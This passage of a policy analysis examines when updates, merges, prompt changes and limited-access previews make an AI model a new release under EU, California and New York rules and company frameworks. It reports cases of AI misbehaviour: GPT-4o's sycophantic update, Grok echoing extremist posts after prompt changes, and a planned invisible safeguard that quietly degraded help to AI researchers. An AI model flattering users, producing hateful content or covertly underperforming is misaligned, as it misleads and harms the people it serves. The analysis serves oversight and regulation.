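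If a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, the guidelines add together the compute used to train both. Merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP from separate pre-training runs would give a model of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is presumed to have systemic risk although neither original is. Averaging takes almost no compute and may produce a model no more capable than the originals. If both originals came from the same pre-training run, all three are one model. If they came from separate runs, the guidelines don't specify whether the merged model continues the lifecycle of one of them or starts its own.

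### The August 2025 cut-off

The EU definition currently matters most for timing because of the exemption for older models. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but models on the EU market before August 2, 2025 are exempt until August 2, 2027. The guidelines extend this exemption to the whole life of the model.

If Heron had gone on sale in the EU in May 2025, Osprey could launch in December 2026 and still have almost eight months before the rules applied to it. The Commission accepts this consequence and says in its FAQ that the transitional period may still cover a "release" happening now.

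Developers therefore have a reason to keep building on an old pre-training run, and to describe a large new training run as a continuation of it. The guidelines define a large pre-training run as the foundational run that builds a model's general abilities, but don't say how many FLOP of further training would count as a new one. A company that entered the market after the cut-off has no old model to extend and must comply at once. The April draft would have limited the advantage of having an old model, because the model would have lost its exemption from the duties on systemic risk once its provider added about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

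The incentive is probably modest. A developer that skipped a new pre-training run just to postpone some documentation and risk assessment would fall behind its competitors, and the benefit of the delay shrinks every month. The incentive is more likely to affect how a company labels a model it was going to build anyway.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as recruitment software. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to the rules for general-purpose models and repeats the date of August 2, 2027. It also gives two dates in 2026 for the guidelines, but these look like mistakes rather than signs of a revised version, because the Commission's page dates the guidelines to July 18, 2025, and the content Mayer Brown describes matches that text.

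The Omnibus kept a different approach for high-risk systems already in use, most of which stay outside the new rules until their design changes significantly. Under that approach, Osprey would have lost its exemption on the day it launched, but someone would first have had to decide which changes are significant.

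## How much change requires a new report or assessment

California's SB 53 already depends on such a decision, because a developer must publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines twelve terms but does not define that phrase.

### A phrase that two states leave to developers

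The report is modest. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer (one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before) must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. The law doesn't prescribe tests for a modified version, and the developer summarises whatever assessments its own framework calls for.

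The legislature required large developers to define "substantially modified" themselves. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer must follow its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The developer can change the criterion at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

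Smaller frontier developers must also produce the basic report for a substantially modified version. But they don't have to publish a framework, so they don't have to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

The law also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare the new one with. If Heron were a frontier model, its developer could compare the July 8 snapshot with the one it replaced, or with the last version that had a report. If each version is compared only with the one it replaced, a series of small updates might never lead to a second report.

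New York's RAISE Act doesn't define the phrase either, so a company can probably use the same criterion in both states.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It took public comments until June 1, 2026. The terms it must review don't include "substantially modified" or "deploy", although these two decide when a report is due. For the three terms it must review, the department has to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model or company is covered. Developers don't have to consider this when they write their own criteria for a substantial modification.

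### What the developers wrote

The most usable criterion comes from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The passage doesn't mention SB 53, but it uses the term "substantial modification". Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it outside the company, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment if it meets two conditions:

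1. It has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.
2. Google believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

Google checks the first condition when a post-training run ends. It compares the new checkpoints with the last fully assessed one on origin, size, the kinds of data they handle and general benchmark scores. For the second condition, it may run quick automated tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

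Suppose the July 8 version of Heron is much better at mathematics but no better at hacking or anything else Google considers dangerous. It meets the first condition but probably not the second, so it needs no full assessment. If its hacking score had doubled and come close to the level Google treats as critical, it would probably meet both.

Because Google compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, many small updates can add up to a substantial modification. This closes a gap that SB 53 leaves open. But Google does not quantify "meaningful" or "material", and its test is based on gains in capability, so a model that has become less honest without becoming more capable could avoid a new assessment. The test also determines only whether Google assesses the model again, not whether it publishes a report.

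OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026 for California's law and the EU Code of Practice, contains no criterion for "substantially modified". OpenAI says it will update a model report, which it treats as the equivalent of California's transparency report, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". One of its examples is further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities. However, this condition applies only to models that are subject to the EU AI Act. The restriction may rarely matter for models sold on both continents, but if OpenAI kept a model out of Europe, Californians could not tell from the framework when an update would lead to a new report.

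xAI (2025), the developer of the Grok models, stated in December 2025 that its framework complied with SB 53. It planned to share benchmark results "upon new major releases", but it didn't explain what makes a release major or a modification substantial. The version that xAI (2026) put into effect on June 30 promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. It adds that xAI "may" run smaller evaluations at certain points, including the release of an updated model, a serious incident, and a change in the model's use that materially increases risk. The first of these would cover every update, but "may" lets xAI skip any of them. The June version doesn't mention California's law.

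Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025. In the announcement, it also recommended a federal law under which developers would update their system cards if models are "substantially modified". Anthropic too did not define the phrase.

The *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (AGORA) covered forthcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones, so it probably didn't cover an update to a model that had fallen behind its competitors. Meta has since revised the framework, and Fortune (2026) reported that Meta evaluated its Muse Spark model under the updated version before deploying it.

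OpenAI and xAI therefore appear to have left out something that SB 53 requires. OpenAI could reply that its conditions for updating a report and its promise of lighter evaluations for updated models it releases describe how it decides when a change requires a new report. That answer is weak because OpenAI presents the document as its California framework, but the conditions cover only models under EU law and the lighter evaluations are optional.

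### Definitions in two other laws

California's AB 2013 defines a similar phrase, "substantial modification," as a new version, release or other update that materially changes a generative AI system's functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer must post documentation about its training data before it makes a generative AI system, or a substantial modification to one, publicly available to Californians.

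This definition is much broader than anything in the companies' frameworks. It has no compute threshold and doesn't require an increase in risk. Any update that makes a chatbot noticeably better at coding seems to qualify, and developers ship such updates every few weeks.

Developers can accept that because the documentation can be very general. xAI's disclosure, appended to the December 2025 framework, covers eight Grok models in about a page. It lists data from the public internet, third parties, users and contractors, as well as data xAI generated itself, and states that collection is ongoing. It also mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback. xAI could start training Grok on a new kind of user rating without having to revise the disclosure.

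The EU AI Act also uses the term "substantial modification", but for high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. Before selling one, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes don't count as substantial modifications.

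The exclusion gives providers a reason to plan their updates and document the plan. It works because a high-risk system has a stated purpose and a fixed list of requirements, so an assessor can check whether the updated system still fits both. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to compare an update with, and its developer often can't predict what further training will change, as with OpenAI's August 2024 update to GPT-4o.

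### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detailed guidance for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Code is voluntary, and providers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for more assessment when a model changes more.

The lightest level consists of quick, often automated evaluations at trigger points that the provider chooses. The provider can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access, for example. The heaviest level is a full assessment, in which the provider identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. A provider must do this before it first places the model on the EU market, and again when the conditions in Measure 7.6 of the Code apply.

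Under Measure 7.6, a provider must update its model report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives several examples:

- The model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave) or its affordances (such as the tools it can use) have materially changed or are about to.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
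- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the new assessment and report, the provider must finish both before it puts the changed model on the market. For other causes, it has a reasonable time after learning of the problem. Measure 7.6 can therefore delay an update even though EU law treats the updated version as the same model, but it sets no minimum wait.

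A provider must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

Appendix 2 of the Code explains that last exemption. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reason to consider it unacceptably risky. The updated model must then meet three conditions for each type of risk. The provider must foresee no materially different way the model could cause harm. The updated model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small differences that don't matter for risk. And the provider must know of no other difference, including in propensities or safeguards,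 that could be expected to increase the risk.

Suppose the old version of Heron solves 40% of a set of hacking problems. A new version that solves 40% could qualify for the exemption, but one that solves 55% could not. However, the last condition depends on what the provider knows, so a provider that never tested for a behaviour can honestly report that it knows of no difference.

OpenAI restates these rules in its own framework, but says it will consider a six-month update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, without mentioning propensities or affordances. A model that had become more deceptive but no more capable could therefore qualify for OpenAI's exemption but not the Code's.

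### Older triggers based on compute and time

Some company policies used to set numerical thresholds for a new assessment. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had received one. Anthropic defined this as a fourfold increase in effective compute in areas relevant to risk, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, in AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), aimed for an evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

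Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. If a developer doubles a model's training compute and adopts a method that gets twice as much from each FLOP, effective compute rises fourfold. That increase would have met Anthropic's threshold but not Google's.

The adjustment is necessary because raw compute can be a poor guide to ability. According to Fortune, Meta said that Muse Spark matched the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Compute is also hard to calculate for post-training, so Anthropic counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no better way to measure the effect.

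By April 2026 Google had moved to the two-part test described above, which has no fixed multiple or interval. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 8, is organised around Risk Reports and covers their timing, publication and external review. The newer approach can take into account what an update does, but it requires someone to decide whether each update is important, which a six-month clock did not.

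### The GPT-4o update under each test

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 came before most of these rules. Suppose that all of them had already been in force.

SB 53 would probably not have applied to GPT-4o, because the model was probably trained with less compute than the law's threshold. OpenAI has not published a compute figure, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote in October 2025 that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so it was probably not among them. New York's law would probably not have applied either, for the same reason.

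If GPT-4o had been large enough for SB 53 to apply, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the new version was substantially modified. The new reward signal and fresher data were reasonable grounds for saying it was. But OpenAI expected the changes to be subtle and would very likely have judged them too minor to require a report. The Attorney General would have had little basis under SB 53 for challenging that judgement unless OpenAI had published a criterion that the update clearly met.

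The update's flattery wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if its total harm were very large, because the harm is spread across many separate conversations. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

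However, under the law, catastrophic risk affects what a large developer must put in the report, not whether the report is due. If a report had been due, OpenAI would have listed the model's languages and intended uses and summarised its tests for dangers such as biological weapons, but it could have left out sycophancy.

AB 2013 would almost certainly have applied, because OpenAI announced that the update improved memory and problem-solving. OpenAI would have had to check that its training-data documentation was up to date before the rollout began. The documentation might have mentioned user feedback as a data source, but readers could not have learned from this that the model had become sycophantic.

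The EU's definition of substantial modification would not have covered ChatGPT as a general chatbot. It might have covered a recruitment tool built on GPT-4o if flattery had made the tool assess candidates less accurately and its provider had not planned for such a change.

The EU Code is the hardest to apply to this update. GPT-4o is much more likely to have exceeded the EU's lower threshold for systemic risk. The update changed a propensity, which the Code names as a possible reason for a new assessment, and harmful manipulation is one of the risks that the Code requires providers to assess. But a new assessment was necessary only if the update gave OpenAI reasonable grounds to doubt its earlier conclusion about systemic risk. Before the launch, test scores were good and testers had only vague doubts, so OpenAI could have concluded in good faith that no new assessment was necessary, and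 even that the new version was similarly safe. By April 27 it had much stronger grounds for doubt, but it was already preparing to withdraw the update.

The companies' current frameworks would have done little better. The improvement in science and mathematics might have met the first condition of Google's test, but the second is whether better capabilities make the model more dangerous. OpenAI believes monitoring after deployment may be the best way to deal with harmful manipulation. The April update partly supports this view, because OpenAI learned of the problem from users' complaints and acted within days. The drawback is that OpenAI learned of it only after people had used the model.

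xAI's framework is the only one of the three that treats sycophancy as a risk in its own right. In 2025 xAI cited OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and listed a sycophancy test among those it might run. It set no maximum score for that test, although it did set one for dishonesty: it would deploy a model only if the model lied in less than half of cases on a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. An update as flattering as OpenAI's could have passed.

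Of all these triggers, the old time limits were the most likely to have required some kind of assessment. If OpenAI had last assessed GPT-4o in full at its launch, the model had accumulated eleven months of post-training by April 2025, well over Anthropic's limit of six months and Google's of three. But the assessment would have looked for dangerous capabilities. And if OpenAI had completed one in March, the time limit would have restarted and the April update would not have triggered another.

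| Test | Would it have applied to the update? | Would it have required a check for flattery? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Probably not: too little compute, and OpenAI would have judged the change minor | No |
| AB 2013 | Almost certainly | No, only training-data documentation |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not to ChatGPT itself | No |
| EU Code, Measure 7.6 | Arguable before launch, stronger afterwards | Possibly, as part of assessing manipulation |
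| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Probably not | No |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Optional lighter evaluation | No |
| xAI, 2026 | Optional smaller evaluation | Possibly |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Yes, if the last full assessment was more than six months old | No |

None of these rules would clearly have required OpenAI to test for sycophancy before April 24. Either the update's low compute or OpenAI's view that it was minor would have been enough to exempt it from the state laws. Even if those laws had applied, the required report would have covered other dangers.

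### How much to leave to developers

The best argument for letting developers decide is that nobody has a good general measure of how much a model has changed. This argument persuaded the European Commission against setting its own threshold. Anthropic argues in its proposal for a transparency law that safety practices are still at an early stage and that standards should be lightweight and able to adapt. The history of compute-based triggers supports this. If California had written Google's 2024 intervals into law, they would have stayed there after Google stopped using them. A developer can revise its framework in a month, while a legislature may need a year or more. Developers also know things that a regulator doesn't, such as which data and reward signals went into an update.

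However, a developer that decides whether its own update needs a report has a conflict of interest, and outsiders will have trouble checking its decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) notes that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the law's provisions on reliability as vague, partly because they don't require developers to keep validating a model or to monitor drift, the gradual change in its behaviour. A developer that doesn't monitor drift may never realise that its model has been substantially modified.

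The April update showed that this can go wrong even without bad faith. OpenAI has since published safety results for several updates that kept an old model name, which its framework doesn't require. It hasn't published a criterion for when an update requires them, so it could stop at any time without breaking one.

The lack of a good measure is a reason to let developers choose different criteria, but not to let them go without one. Google's two-part test shows that a developer can write a criterion specific enough to argue about. Extending such a test from capabilities to propensities, as the EU Code does, would at least make a change like the April one relevant. California could start without a new law, because SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they decide when a change requires a new report. The Attorney General could ask OpenAI and xAI where they have done so.

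## Changes to the service around an unchanged model

Most of these criteria compare one version of a model with another. A developer can also change the service around a model without changing its weights, and users may notice such a change more than a new snapshot.

### Six kinds of change

A provider can rewrite the system prompt, tighten or loosen a filter, route more questions to another model, or connect a new tool.

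It can also change how much computing the model uses for each answer. A model that reasons for longer, or tries a problem several times, usually does better. Suppose Heron solves a certain kind of hacking problem in 20% of attempts. If the service lets it make five independent attempts and checks each one automatically, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Neither the weights nor the training compute that lawmakers use to classify the model has changed.

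Finally, a provider can save money by lowering the model's numerical precision. Rounding the stored weights creates a quantised copy, but rounding only the arithmetic done while the model answers leaves the stored file unchanged.

| Change | What a user might notice | Would a rule about models cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt | A different tone, length or slant | Not unless the rule mentions the prompt |
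| Stricter or looser filter | More refusals, or help with questions the service used to block | Only if safeguards count as part of the model |
| Router sends more questions elsewhere | Some answers become quicker, weaker or more cautious | It covers each model, but probably not the choice between them |
| More or less computing per answer | Slower and better answers, or quicker and worse ones | Not if only training compute counts |
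| New tool | The assistant can now search the web or run code | Not if the weights define the model |
| Lower precision | Often nothing, sometimes odd errors | Only if any change to the stored weights counts, and the provider has rounded them |

### Grok's instructions in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X. Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed its system prompt without authorisation, according to a company statement that VentureBeat published. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. People who asked about unrelated matters, such as business software, got unsolicited remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that the change had bypassed its review process. It promised extra checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts so that the public could review every change.

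Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI, which attributed this to an update to code that feeds into the bot. The update brought back a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and was live for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments and identified three lines as responsible. They told Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to echo extremist posts.

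Publishing the prompts in May did not prevent the July failure. It may not have helped outsiders foresee it either, because the old instructions reached the model through other code. A published prompt is a reliable guide only if it includes every instruction the provider gives the model.

xAI said that the July fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). That is true of the cause, but it lets the model off too lightly. None of the three lines mentioned Jews or Hitler, and a model with firmer training might have followed them without becoming a Nazi. The failure came from the combination, so a test of the model under its usual prompt could easily have missed it.

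### Claude's faults and changed defaults

Anthropic's Claude models gave worse answers in August and early September 2025 because of faults in the infrastructure that runs them. According to the company's notice, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, and its impact grew from August 29. A second bug, according to the same notice, affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later updated its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), to include Opus 3 among the models affected by the second bug.

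Anthropic then published a technical account. According to *Storyboard*, snowan's study notes on that account, the first bug sent short requests to servers meant for very long inputs. The bug affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% at its peak. The notes attribute a third bug to a mismatch in numerical precision at the step where the model picks its next word.

A clearer case comes from the spring of 2026 and involves Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a wave of complaints to three changes:

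- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking had made the program appear frozen. Users found the assistant less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.
- On March 26, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A bug then kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
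- On April 16, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. A later test that removed prompt lines one by one showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The quality problems in Claude Code did not affect the API or the model's weights, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). In late March, a programmer using Opus 4.6 in Claude Code could therefore get noticeably worse results than a company using the same model through the API.

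Anthropic had explained the lower effort setting in a notice inside the program, so that change wasn't silent. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test, and the prompt instruction passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

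### OpenAI's safety router

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those in which the system detected acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. By September 28, OpenAI was testing the router and users were complaining. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the router worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users could not turn the router off or easily tell when it had switched models.

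The safety argument for the router was good. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that experts found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Users whom the router moved from GPT-4o to that version probably got safer answers, although OpenAI did not report the router's effect separately.

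OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A router that acted only on messages with signs of suicidal thoughts would affect one message in 2,000. Yet 0.15% of the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in spring 2025 is 750,000 people. A rule that exempts changes affecting a tiny share of traffic could miss a change that matters greatly to many people.

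### Two products with the same weights

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Its *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has extra filters. When a filter detects a request about, for example, a dangerous area of biology or cybersecurity, the chat app passes the request to the less capable Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

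These filters largely determine what Fable 5 can do. On tests of hacking skill, Mythos 5 scores far ahead of Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 because its filters keep passing the work to that model. Fable and Mythos would count as the same model under a definition based on weights, but could count as two under one based on abilities.

Anthropic can also widen access to the model's abilities by loosening a filter. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because perfecting the filter first would have delayed general access by weeks or months. On August 7, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained filter that cut biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's tests. Users could then get Fable's help with lab results and many clinical questions, though Anthropic still blocked help with professional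 research in areas such as virology.

One of Fable's safeguards was originally invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the first version of the system card, which said that Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness on requests about building frontier AI models and would not tell the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The methods included modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and a light form of fine-tuning. This kind of fine-tuning usually trains a small set of extra weights, so it is unclear whether it changes the model or only the service around it.

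Researchers objected, and within two days Anthropic apologised and said it would make these interventions visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reasons for making them invisible at first. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time, and that it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it sooner. It revised the system card on June 11 to describe the new behaviour. This shows that a company can update a safety document soon after changing a filter, at least when it is under pressure.

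### Where the law draws the line

The EU's duties for general-purpose AI apply to the model, but the Code of Practice also covers much of the service around it. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of models "and not AI systems", but those providers must still consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system's architecture, the software that will contain the model, and the computing power available for each answer. A provider that runs its own chatbot must monitor the model as part of that chatbot and include the system prompt in its report to the AI Office.

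The Code's glossary treats versions with different tools or safeguards as one model. Fable and Mythos would therefore count as one model, and the report would have to describe how their safeguards and risks differ.

Measure 7.6 of the Code can require a new assessment before a deliberate change goes live. Its examples of such changes include new tools, new integrations and more computing per answer. But the measure applies only if the change materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risks. Anthropic could argue that its August filter didn't undermine those reasons, because the company had verified that the filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

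Most of the other changes would also fall outside this duty. The lower effort setting in Claude Code made the product worse but no more dangerous. The Grok failures come closer to falling under it, since the Code lists hateful and radicalising content among the example risks that providers must draw on. However, xAI could not have assessed either change in advance, because it had not authorised the new prompt in May or, as far as its account shows, the return of the old instructions in July.

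Under California and New York law, a new prompt or tool cannot turn a smaller model into a "frontier model", because it adds no training compute. It could still create a "substantially modified version" of a model already covered, if the developer's criterion includes such changes. Google's criterion probably doesn't, because a new tool produces no new checkpoint for Google to compare.

California's AB 2013 comes closest to covering the whole service, because adding code execution to a chatbot would seem to count as a substantial modification under it. But the law requires only training-data documentation, and connecting a tool doesn't change the training data.

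### Regulating the model or the service

The argument for regulating the whole service is that people use the service, and its safety may depend on parts other than the weights. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt in its own chat app. Customers who build their own apps through the API may not benefit from that prompt, and a careless edit to it could bring the problem back without a new snapshot.

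The usual reply is that changes to a service are numerous, easy to reverse and often urgent. Some are urgent. OpenAI first tried to fix GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt. In July 2025, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to stop it from looking up Elon Musk's opinions, and said a fix to the model itself was still in progress, as The Decoder (2025) reported. A compulsory wait would have prolonged both problems. But the three changes to Claude Code were meant to save time or tokens, and the new biology filter took weeks to prepare. A few days' notice would have done little harm in any of these four cases.

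Being able to reverse a change limits harm less than it might seem. A provider can restore an old setting quickly, but only after it has noticed the problem and accepted that the change was a mistake. Grok's old instructions stayed in place for 16 hours, Claude Code's lower effort setting for 34 days, and the first of the 2025 infrastructure bugs for 30 days. Some harm also outlasts the change, because tightening a filter again doesn't remove any weapon instructions that somebody obtained while it was looser.

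The number of changes makes it hard to file a report on each one, but less hard to test them. After the spring of 2026, Anthropic said it would run a broad set of evaluations on every system prompt change to Claude Code. A regulator would have trouble reading that many reports, let alone approving the changes. It would also have to deal with the many companies that build services on someone else's model, each with its own prompt and tools. Advance approval also cannot prevent bugs or stop a rogue employee from making a change without permission.

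For timing rules, it is better to keep treating the model as the thing released, but to define it together with the safeguards, tools and computing limits under which the developer judged it safe. If Anthropic removed Fable's filters and offered Mythos 5 to everybody, that would be a new release, even though customers had been using the same weights since June. Tightening a filter would not count as one. This definition works reasonably well for filters, tools and computing limits, because a developer can usually tell whether a change gives users access to more dangerous abilities. It works badly for prompts, since few reviewers would have classified an instruction to match the tone of a post as the removal of a safeguard.

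## Who must have access before a model counts as released

Since June 2026, a small group of Anthropic's partners has been able to use Mythos 5 without Fable's extra filters. Whether Anthropic has released the unfiltered model depends on whose access counts. People use the word "release" differently in such cases. Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, on April 7. Willison (2026) wrote that the company "didn't release" it and had instead made it available to a very restricted set of partners, while Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that it had decided to "release the model to a small number of partners".

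### One outsider is enough under the state laws

Under California's SB 53, according to the text in AGORA, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model or combine it with other software. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not mention payment or the general public. A developer that gives a single bank access to its model for the bank's own work has therefore deployed it, and must publish its transparency report by the time it gives the bank access.

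A developer doesn't deploy a model by making it available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception covers Heron's outside testers, who get access on March 20 to look for faults. The forty companies in the April 20 preview fall outside it if they use Heron for ordinary work.

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws as nearly identical. The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same definition of "deploy" and the same exception. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a bill from July 2026, copies both and adds only that the model must be available in interstate or foreign commerce.

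The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* widens the exception by one word, to "researching, developing, or evaluating the frontier model". The research still has to be about the model, so a university group that studies how Heron reasons would qualify, but a group that uses Heron to study proteins would not. A developer that wanted to offer an early model to scientists would benefit from a looser reading.

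None of these four texts defines "third party". They do define "affiliate", but use the term mainly to add up a corporate group's revenue. A large technology group could therefore let all its subsidiaries use a new model and argue that no third party had received it.

### New York's first version covered the developer's own use

New York originally passed a broader definition. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined "deploy" as "to use a frontier model" or to make one foreseeably available to third parties, so the developer's own use counted. The act made exceptions for training or developing the frontier model, evaluating it or other frontier models, and complying with federal or state laws.

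If the company's employees used Heron to write advertisements, the company would have deployed it. Using Heron to help build its successor would arguably have counted as deployment too, because the exception for development covered only "the frontier model", and employees who build a successor are not developing Heron. The exception for evaluation, by contrast, covered "the frontier model or other frontier models". The company could reply that the legislature can hardly have meant to restrict research more than testing, but a court might have applied the two exceptions as written.

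The definition in that version determined when a large developer's obligations applied. Before deploying a model, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and put safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed this text on December 19, 2025, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The final version dropped the ban and removed the developer's own use from the definition.

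### The EU looks for supply in the course of business

Under the EU AI Act, a provider makes a model available when it supplies the model to others in the EU, to use or to pass on, "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anybody pays. The first time a provider does this, it places the model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include examples such as an API, a cloud service, a public download and a chatbot on a website. They also include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure, so one customer can be enough here too.

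A model can reach the EU market through a customer outside Europe. If Heron's developer gives the model only to an American company, and that company builds it into a product it sells in the EU, Heron enters the EU market the day the product does. The developer is the provider unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. A developer that wants to keep a preview out of Europe needs to write that exclusion into its contracts.

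The Act has no testing exception like California's. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", but that doesn't settle whether a preview places a model on the market. On that question, the European Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules. Under that guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not yet placed them on the market. Heron's developer could rely on this while outside testers examine an unfinished snapshot. The developer's case would be much weaker once customers were paying for Heron and using it every day.

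### How the companies' own frameworks treat limited access

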